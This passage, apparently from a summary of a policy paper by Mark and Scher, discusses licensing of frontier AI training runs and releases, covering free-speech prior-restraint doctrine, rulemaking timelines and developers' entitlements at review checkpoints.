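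They leave open whether approval should cover large training runs as well as releases. One reason they see for covering training runs is that someone could steal an unreleased model and use it, whereas a failed drug usually sits harmlessly on a shelf.

### Free speech and prompt decisions

In the United States, a developer could challenge a licensing law as a restriction on speech. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect the algorithms that engineers write and the text that people produce with a model, but not the model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. A licence required before speaking is a prior restraint. Courts can accept one if the law sets clear standards, requires a prompt decision, provides access to a court and makes the government justify a refusal. Much of this test comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state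 system for approving films.

On this view, a review with no deadline is open to legal challenge, and so is refusal by default. The last safeguard fits poorly with drug-style approval, where the company has to prove that its product is safe. A law could require the developer to supply the test results and the reviewer to explain, and defend in court, why those results justify a refusal.

These safeguards may not apply, however. A law that regulates when and how people speak, regardless of what they say, doesn't need them, and courts have often upheld controls on what software does. A limit on the size of a training run looks like that kind of rule. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon looks more like a rule about content, which the government would have to tailor narrowly to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume strong protection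 for speech and include the safeguards. A fixed deadline and published criteria would help developers even if no court required them.

They see the time it takes to write the rules as a bigger obstacle. White House review of a draft can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final version 90 more. That makes seven to eight months, not counting the drafting, and a complicated rule with 180 days of comment would take a year. Congress could exempt the agency from parts of this process. It could also put the review clock and the default, which would seldom need to change, in the law and let the agency update the tests.

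Mark and Scher also recommend that the law define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. If reviews happen at checkpoints, the law should state that permission to start a run does not include permission to finish it. Otherwise, a company halted on day 35 may claim that the government has taken away something it had already granted. If a court then needed 60 days to hear the company's appeal, keeping the chips available would cost $300 million if they stood idle and $60 million if they kept 80 percent of their value. A company refused before it had leased any chips could wait for a ruling without paying for them.
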